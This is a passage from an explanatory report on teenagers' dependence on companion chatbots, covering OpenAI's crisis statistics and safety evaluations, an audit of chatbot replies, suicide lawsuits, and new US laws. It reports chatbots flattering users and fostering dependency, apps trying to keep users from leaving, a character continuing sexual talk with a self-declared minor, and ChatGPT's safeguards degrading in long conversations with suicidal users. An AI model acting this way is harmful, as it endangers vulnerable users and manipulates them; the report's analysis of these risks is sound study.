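Harm this rare still matters when so many people use the product. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. One in 10,000 of them would be 80,000 people. Rare benefits matter for the same reason. If a chatbot persuaded one desperate user in 10,000 to wake a parent, a trial of 1,000 people would probably miss that too.

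Epidemiologists often use case-control studies for outcomes this rare. They could compare young people who had attempted suicide with equally distressed young people who had not, and check whether long personal conversations with chatbots had been more common beforehand in the first group. Even if they had been, despair might have led to the longer conversations rather than resulted from them.

### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

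OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of crisis or unusual attachment in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number, if there are 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
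| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. The estimates combine users of all ages. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people already in danger may turn to it for help.

If a trial of 1,000 people were representative of ChatGPT's users, one or two participants on average would write about suicidal plans in a given week, with a 22 per cent chance that none would.

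The percentages are uncertain because even small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate when a sign is rare. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users write about suicidal plans, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 135 people correctly and about 200 wrongly, so the measured share will be 0.33 per cent, more than double the true 0.15 per cent. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing this to testing for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

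### How length can weaken safeguards

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, to respond with empathy and to direct people to help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Separate classifiers block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and is correctly pointed to a hotline, but many messages later gets an answer that breaks the rules. The company also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

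OpenAI didn't explain why the training degrades, but the way language models work suggests a possible reason. A model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. At the third message, there is little earlier text to influence the reply, compared with what the model learned in training. By the three-hundredth, the conversation may include a hundred or more of the chatbot's replies, perhaps all warm, agreeable and supportive of the user. A reply that contradicts the user and insists on calling a parent would break that pattern, so the model may be less likely to write one.

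A persona or a story can have the same effect. If a boy and a chatbot have spent two hours writing a story about a doomed knight, and the boy writes a line about dying, the most natural response is to continue the story. The boy may mean the knight or himself, and the more consistently the chatbot stays in character, the less likely it is to ask which.

Risk can also build up over messages that look harmless one at a time, so a classifier that reads only the latest message can find nothing to block. Suppose Amir, the 17-year-old who sent 300 messages on the night his girlfriend left him, writes early in the evening that he can't see the point of next year. Two hours later he asks who might take his dog, and then he asks for help with a letter to his little brother. A boy about to leave for university might make the same requests. After Amir's first message, though, they are reasons to ask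 him directly whether he is thinking about suicide and to urge him to get someone to sit with him.

Even safeguards that never weakened would fail more often in long conversations, because each reply is another chance to fail. If each reply to a person in crisis has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 100 such replies are all safe is only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). People in the worst state may also talk longest. A high rate of failure in long conversations therefore wouldn't prove that length had weakened the safeguards. To show that, testers would have to send the same dangerous message to the same model after five turns and again after 200, and compare the replies.

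### Have the safeguards improved?

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the 15 August version on sets of difficult conversations. Another language model graded the replies and passed those that contained nothing OpenAI's rules forbid.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
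| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The two largest gains probably overstate how much the model improved. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score low and almost any change would have looked like progress. It also introduced the tests on reliance and delusions at the same time as the update designed to fix those problems. The self-harm tests were older, and the gains on them were smaller, at 6 and 8.5 percentage points. On the instructions test, 11 per cent of the new model's replies still failed, but the test uses deliberately hard cases, so this isn't the failure rate in everyday use.

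Clinicians also preferred the new model. They found that it gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 42 per cent fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. Any two clinicians judging the same answer agreed in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases.

One of OpenAI's sample replies shows why agreement is hard. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that the user deserves connection with others too, but adds that it can be there at any time and ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier. A clinician could praise that question as a way to find out what has gone wrong with the user's friendships, or object that it invites an attached user to keep chatting.

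OpenAI built a separate test set of long conversations, based on real situations in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable. The risk to a user depends on whether the company counted whole conversations or individual replies. If 5 per cent of conversations went wrong, a user would face a one in 20 chance of a failure in each conversation. If 5 per cent of replies did, a conversation with 20 risky moments would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one bad reply (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming that the failures are independent.

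OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses conversations like Amir's, where the danger lies in the combination of messages. The company trained ChatGPT to reinterpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress. It also introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT consults them only when there is a serious safety concern. If Amir wrote about next year on Tuesday and asked about the dog in a new chat on Thursday, such a note could help ChatGPT connect the two.

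In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how often the replies were safe. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent is a 50 per cent improvement, and so is a rise from 60 to 90 per cent, but the first leaves four times as many failures. When the danger was spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The notes ChatGPT used scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could lead it to treat a contented user as suicidal or to overlook a real warning.

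Results on OpenAI's own tests have improved, probably by a good deal. But the company doesn't report any of these scores by age, so it is less clear how much safer a 15-year-old is. Teenagers may write about a crisis differently from the adults most clinicians see, with a joke, a song lyric or "idk whats the point lol". In a convincing test, someone outside the company would play a distressed 15-year-old over several long evenings and publish how often each model detected the distress.

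### An audit of replies to distressed users

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 47,000 turns of conversation between people and three chatbots, whereas most tests of chatbots use messages that researchers wrote in advance. Users donated 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. Another 386 came from an experiment in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The researchers left out role-play unrelated to the user's real life.

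A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, including distress with an outside cause, such as Hanna's quarrel, and distress from within, such as hopelessness. It also sorted each reply into one of seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, validation, and a single type covering pushback, setting limits and referral to outside help. The researchers estimated each chatbot's "response policy", the probability of each type of reply given the user's state.

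The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. Each type of reply *a* has a value Q(s, a) in each state *s*, and its probability is proportional to e^Q(s, a). For example, if the value of advice is 0.7 higher than the value of a question, the chatbot gives advice about twice as often as it asks a question. The values describe how the chatbot behaves but don't show what its maker trained it to do. Overall, the estimates predicted replies about as well as simple counting would have.

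When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical advice, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI's replies were spread across all the response types, probably because the conversations involved 112 characters. These gaps may partly reflect who took part, since Replika and Character.AI users chose which conversations to donate, while the GPT-4.1 users were in an experiment.

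More importantly, over the four weeks with GPT-4.1, the model's rate of follow-up questions to users in distress from within fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The combined rate of pushback, limits and referrals rose by nearly 4 points a week, almost entirely because GPT-4.1 set limits or sent people elsewhere more often. The mix of users' states stayed much the same from week to week, so a change in how often people were distressed doesn't explain the shift.

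Chu and colleagues consider the shift a failure because they think follow-up questions are the replies most likely to keep people working through a problem instead of brooding on it. But OpenAI trains its models to direct people to outside help when they mention suicide, and a referral may be the better reply for a distressed user who relies on the chatbot too much. However, a follow-up question can be the only way to learn that a teenager is in danger. A clinician judging a particular reply would need to know what the user had said before and whether they followed the referral.

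The audit can't show that long conversations make chatbots less safe, because it measured change from week to week, not within a single conversation, and half of the GPT-4.1 conversations had 30 turns or fewer. Most of the distress it recorded was not a suicidal crisis. The participants used GPT-4.1 with only minimal instructions, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT with all its safeguards. The language model used to sort the replies identified only about a third of those that pushed back, set limits or referred people elsewhere, so such replies were more common than reported. The researchers compared younger and older users but reported no results for minors.

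In one exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions about distress with an outside cause 27 percentage points less often when people had more depression, anxiety and loneliness. If that result holds up in a larger sample, GPT-4.1 asks fewer of these questions to the people who most need them.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, alleging that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the app's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

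Character.AI defended itself partly on free speech grounds, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Garcia's main claims were that the app's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn users, and in May 2025 a federal court allowed them to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if true. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* adds that the court left open whether the chatbot was a "product", and that the parties settled before it ruled on the merits.

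The case therefore ended without a finding on what caused Sewell's death. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage and that OpenAI's design for engagement conflicted with its safety measures.

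Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs later asked a court to handle their cases together with the Raines'. They wrote in their petition that the plaintiffs in all eight cases accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery, efforts to prolong the conversation and availability at any hour. The evidence that these features foster dependency is uneven. In Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults, for instance, a relationship-seeking manner increased attachment but memory made little difference.

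OpenAI published its statement about long conversations just after news of the Raines' suit. The statement mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but not Adam. In it, OpenAI admits that the safeguards can weaken, but not that they weakened in Adam's conversations or that this led to his death. In court, OpenAI argues, among other things, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agrees, claims that depend on product law will be harder to win.

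On 3 February 2026, a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and approved a joint team of lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

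More families have sued since. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several of them, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local news report from 1 December, counts 33 coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families were still in court in late 2026. According to Mondaq, the court in the Raines' case has not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

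Causation will be the hardest of the three to prove. Complete chat logs can show how long Adam talked to ChatGPT, when it pointed him to help and whether its replies became less safe as the conversations went on, but not what he would have done if it had replied differently.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 may not face the same difficulty. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. That charge depends largely on what the company knew and what it told parents. The states also allege that OpenAI meant ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency, and proving this would require evidence of the company's intent.

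## What reduces dependence, and what do laws now require?

Some teenagers cut down on a companion app when they notice how much of their life it takes up, and others when they find friends or a partner. Companies and lawmakers mostly use other remedies, such as break reminders, time limits, age checks and rules against flattery. In one large trial, adults became less attached to a chatbot that behaved less like a friend. Most American laws on companion chatbots do not take effect until 2027, so it is too early to judge what they achieve.

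### How teenagers stop

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how teenagers describe their own overuse of companion chatbots. The researchers searched the Reddit forum for Character.AI users for posts written between January 2023 and April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out writers who seemed to be 13 to 17, then removed irrelevant posts by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts. One researcher sorted the posts by what they described, sometimes placing a post in several categories.

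| What the post described | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to a character | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting the app before everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Realising how much the app was affecting their life | 40 | 12.6% |
| Asking how to quit | 36 | 11% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 24 | 7.6% |
| Using the app less after new social contact | 18 | 5.7% |
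| Leaving because the app had become too censored | 17 | 5.4% |
| Quitting and coming back | 15 | 4.7% |

Some of the use was extreme. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Another had skipped classes to use the app, and a third had stopped answering the friend who first showed it to them.

The most common step towards stopping was realising there was a problem, but teenagers often got no further. Many were asking strangers how to quit, and some had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Spending time with other people seems to have worked with less effort. Several teenagers said the urge faded once they were seeing friends, and one saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. It isn't certain which came first, though, because a teenager who already feels better may see more of her friends and also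 need the chatbot less.

In almost as many posts, the reason was that new filters had made the characters dull. One user quit when the filters blocked even hugs. Making a product worse reduces its use, but 22 posts expressed distress or anger at such changes, and six described trying similar apps.

These percentages can't be generalised to all teenagers. The researchers searched for words like "addict", so they found people in trouble rather than contented users. The sample probably also misses many who stopped easily, because someone who drifted away to friends or a team is unlikely to return to the forum to report it. The 5.7 per cent may therefore understate how often friends replace a chatbot. The researchers also couldn't verify anyone's age or check whether those who said goodbye stayed away.

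### Changing what the chatbot does

A **break reminder** interrupts a session so that the user can decide whether to continue. Since January 2026, California has required one every three hours for users whom the company knows to be minors. Few of them will ever see one. Hanna's hour-long conversation about the quarrel was too short to trigger a reminder, and so are Leila's ten messages a night. The teenager with 89 hours a week would see about four a day, but the posts suggest that such users already know they use chatbots too much.

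The timing of prompts to stop may matter more than their frequency. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research on video games in which players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before leaving, and research on social media in which casual, non-judgemental prompts helped teenagers act more deliberately. They propose that chatbots should offer natural stopping points. In Hanna's case, that point came when she had a draft of the text to her friend.

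**A statement that the chatbot is not human** is meant to keep users from mistaking simulated care for real care, but many attached teenagers already know the care is simulated. One wrote of feeling anxious when away from the bot, and bad while chatting because the bots are fake. The notice reminds a user like that of a painful fact without reducing the attachment. The Drexel team also warns that an impersonal stock message can deepen the isolation of someone who has just tried to confide.

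**Less relational replies** have better evidence behind them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial with British adults, people relied slightly less on a distant model than on a relationship-seeking one, and their wellbeing was no worse. The topic of conversation mattered more, so making a chatbot more distant might not change much if it still talks with Hanna about her feelings every evening. The company could also lose young users to a competitor whose chatbot still claims to care, because younger adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred that kind.

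**Referral to people** addresses loneliness itself, and the posts about new friends make it the most promising of the four ideas. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, lead researcher Afsaneh Razi says chatbots should help users build confidence in forming relationships offline. She also wants several "off-ramps" that let users leave on their own terms.

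Some teenagers have no suitable person to turn to. Several had created characters as father figures because their own parents were absent or hurtful. "Talk to a parent" is poor advice for them, and a chatbot that repeats it may end the conversation without getting them any help. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest building anonymous peer groups into chatbot apps, since these teenagers were already asking each other for advice on Reddit. The groups would connect them with real people, but adults would need to moderate the discussions.

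### Detecting a pattern

No single message shows that a person is dependent. In the main study for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to call a conversation high-risk if it contained one worrying thing, such as flirtation or a mention of suicide, while experts looked at how often something came up and for how long.

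The *YouthSafe* project produced a model that flags risky exchanges as they happen. Yu and colleagues trained and tested it on 12,449 labelled snippets, some real and some written by a language model. They measured its performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system catches most of the risky snippets and is usually right when it flags one. The model scored 0.88, while existing filters ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.73 for Aegis.

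The gap is partly due to different definitions of risk. The older filters look for content such as threats, sexual material and self-harm, while the *YouthSafe* list also includes a chatbot giving relationship advice. Hanna's request for help with a text message could count as a risk, and a filter that ignored it would then score lower on this test, even though many parents would be glad she had asked someone. The new model also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data and labels as the test.

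For dependence, the main limitation is that the researchers labelled single exchanges. Each of Leila's ten messages might pass on its own, even though it is worrying that she sends them every night. To notice this, a company would have to track when she returns and what she talks about over several weeks. It would then hold a detailed record of a 17-year-old's worst evenings, a serious loss of privacy even if the company used the record only to help her.

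### Parents and age checks

Parental controls let an adult set limits that a teenager may not manage to keep alone. But they depend on the parent knowing about the chatbot, and in RAND's later survey, most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. In the interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents wanted notifications about many sensitive topics, while experts preferred to alert parents only in a crisis. The experts' caution is sensible, because a girl who expects her mother to get a summary may stop confiding in the chatbot and still not confide in her mother.

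Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which 76 per cent of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star. The ratings show how much children resent the apps, but they don't show that the apps fail, because children would also resent a limit that worked.

An age check determines who gets the restricted version of a product, but doesn't reduce dependence by itself. The simplest kind, typing in a date of birth, is also the easiest to cheat. Telling the chatbot that you are underage may not help either. In their larger collection of Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user who told a role-play character that they were underage, and the character continued using sexual language.

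### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is a test of the bluntest remedy. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose these chats with its characters by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.

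To soften the loss, the company consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their chats, and apologised to them in a letter, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. It also arranged for two outside services, Koko and ThroughLine, to help users at risk find support. Mental health professionals still warned that a sudden cut-off could be stressful for dependent users. Teenagers had described such distress in the Drexel posts, all written before the ban. One couldn't sleep for fear that a character would be gone by morning, and another grieved for several deleted characters despite knowing that the dependence had been unhealthy.

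Character.AI replaced minors' chats with "Stories", in which they choose characters and a genre and then make choices as a plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure book. The format removes open-ended confiding but keeps some of the fiction. KnowTechie's *Character.ai introduces Stories* describes both anger and relief on the company's Reddit forum, including one user who was mad about the change but happy that their addiction might finally end.

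The ban took away a hobby that some young users enjoyed. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who studied young people's use of Character.AI argue that it also stopped playful and creative experiments. The ban had little obvious benefit for a boy who wrote pirate stories and went to bed at ten.

What users did next matters most for dependence, and reports of their feelings can't show that. Some may have lied about their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks when the company announced them. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in.

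Others may have switched to apps that aren't necessarily safer. When users said goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' test, PolyBuzz tried to keep them from leaving more than twice as often as Character.AI did, so a teenager who switched to PolyBuzz would probably find it harder to leave.

Records from children's devices, like those that Maheux and colleagues used, could show whether the ban reduced children's chatbot use. Researchers would take children who used Character.AI in October 2025 and compare their time on every AI app before and after the cut-off. If time on PolyBuzz and ChatGPT rose by as much as time on Character.AI fell, the ban only moved their use to other apps.

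### The American laws

States have been quick to pass laws on chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) counts 12 laws because it includes only those on companion chatbots, two of them from 2025, and treats laws on chatbots that pose as therapists separately. California and New York have each passed a second, stricter law since those counts.

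All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The laws differ most on engagement and dependence. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's law have no special protections for minors. Most of the others require companies to take reasonable measures against practices such as rewarding users for chatting more or discouraging a child from seeking help from adults.

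The table compares six laws. Its entry for Washington's rule on engagement comes from IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, and the reminder intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law | In force | Rules on engagement or dependence | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | Yes | None specific | AI notice every three hours; suicide procedure |
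| California, SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | AI notice; suicide procedure; limits on sexual content |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Limits on "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors | AI notice, hourly for minors; suicide procedure |
| Colorado | 2027 | Reasonable measures against replies to minors that simulate emotional dependence | AI notice; age estimation; suicide procedure |
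| New York, S. 9051-B | January 2027 | No flattery, unprompted emotional questions or reuse of personal details with minors | Age checks; no sexual content |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Time limits; memory and notifications off; no encouragement of emotional reliance | Age checks; risk assessments; audits |

Only Hawaii's law, New York's first law and SB 243 are in force in December 2026, so companies still decide which safeguards most American teenagers get.

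California nearly regulated engagement earlier. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes a companion chatbot bill that would have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging users to chat more. SB 243, as passed, requires a break reminder instead. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after changes the industry had requested, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

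### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second law on 10 September 2026. It bears the name of Adam Raine, and Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children* records that it passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The full text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18 that only a parent can change:

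- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day with one company's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest or praising the child excessively. One clause directly addresses emotional dependence by covering "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support".

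The time limits would sharply cut the heaviest use. The teenager with 89 hours a week could spend at most 14 on one company's chatbots, 84 per cent less, but could then switch to another company's app. The limits would not help Leila. They also make no exception for a child in the middle of a painful conversation when the hour runs out, though the separate crisis rules would still require a referral.

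Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new defaults don't start until 1 July. Under the text as signed, California appears to have neither the old break reminder nor the new time limits for those six months.

Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the law's definition of a companion chatbot doesn't require a system to be designed for companionship, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. They also explain that companies that exclude minors must check ages and publish how they do so, but are exempt from most of the other duties. This gives companies with few young customers a good reason to exclude them, and more teenagers could then lose a chatbot as Character.AI's users did.

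### Hanna's conversation under the new rules

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, places more limits on what a chatbot may write. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", but exempts some, such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else.

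Hanna's late-night exchange about the text to her friend shows how much the laws differ. SB 243 would allow every reply the chatbot gave her. If the two newer laws cover her chatbot and the company knows she is 15, then on a plain reading they would treat the replies as follows.

| What the chatbot wrote | Adam's Law | New York's new law |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how long she had felt this way | Allowed | Probably banned, since she had asked for help with a text |
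| Said anyone would be lucky to have a friend as caring as her | Restricted if the praise is excessive | Probably banned as flattery |
| Mentioned the birthday she had told it about last week | Off unless a parent allows it | Banned |
| Said it cared about her | Restricted as a claim of emotion | Banned |
| Said it was there all night | Restricted if it encourages reliance | Possibly banned as implying a relationship |

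New York's law therefore bans most of what might have kept Hanna writing. It would also ban some things that might help, because it is hard to distinguish a useful question about feelings from an "unsolicited" one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

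The rule on memory could weaken protection in a crisis because it forbids a chatbot from using anything about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session, and the bill states no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries use such information when they connect what Amir wrote on Tuesday with what he asks on Thursday. California's law avoids the problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules, but it is uncertain whether those rules could add an exception that the law lacks.

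### Washington and abroad

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS. The federal bills it summarizes cover the same range as measures in the states. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require notices that the chatbot isn't human, crisis information and a break reminder after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act would require similar reminders and fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. But it would also block states from legislating on the same matters, so it could replace stricter state rules with a reminder that few children would see.

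The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered companies including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The orders could reveal internal records on engagement that outsiders lack, but an inquiry does not by itself change how a chatbot behaves.

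The European Union's AI Act also applies to dependence, but indirectly. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that made lonely 14-year-olds dependent might fall under this ban, but a regulator would have to establish the harm. The Act also requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules of December 2025, which would require companies to watch for signs of it and remind users to pause after two hours. Australia's online safety codes and Britain's Online Safety Act are mainly meant to keep harmful content, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm, away from children.

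### Objections

Age checks raise the most practical objection, because a company can't identify minors without learning something about every user. To limit this, California will have a phone's operating system collect the user's age when someone sets up the account and pass on only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. The bracket is only as accurate as the age that person enters. For chatbots in a web browser, Eichen and Leong report that proposed regulations would not accept a user's stated age but would allow face scans, identity documents or cryptographic proofs of age. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data after the check.

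These safeguards address part of the objection, since an age bracket reveals much less than a passport does. But a 19-year-old who wants to ask about something he is ashamed of may still not want to show his face first, and an adult who refuses will get either the children's version or no access.

JCOTS describes a debate over whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech, and whether users have a right to receive them. Rules about time limits or notifications seem less open to a free speech challenge than New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. JCOTS recommends, for other reasons, that legislators target design features rather than content. In a chatbot the two overlap, since a follow-up question is both part of what the chatbot says and a way to keep the user in the conversation.

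Some teenagers object that the rules may take away support. In the larger collection of Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, one wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual content but wanted to keep the comfort and the stories. Adam's Law allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but a cautious company facing penalties of up to $15,000 per child in California, or $25,000 per violation in New York, may decide that it is safest to give an unhappy 15-year-old only a helpline number.

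Businesses complain that the rules are costly and too broad. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State argued that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover homework tutors and reading aids. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2023* analyzes a related bill. In it, the American Innovators Network objects to the burden on startups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute says the bill doesn't go far enough. Adam's Law partly addresses the startups' concern by exempting companies with revenue under $500 million from independent audits until 2032. That exemption could include small companion apps whose characters plead with users to stay.

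The strictest rules also end at 18, although young adults in RAND's later survey were more likely than the youngest teenagers to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. When Leila turns 18, her chatbot may flatter her, remember every bad night and message her at bedtime. JCOTS suggests instead that everyone start with a less flattering and less human-like chatbot, which adults can choose to change. Leila would then at least have to ask for the version that is harder to stop using.
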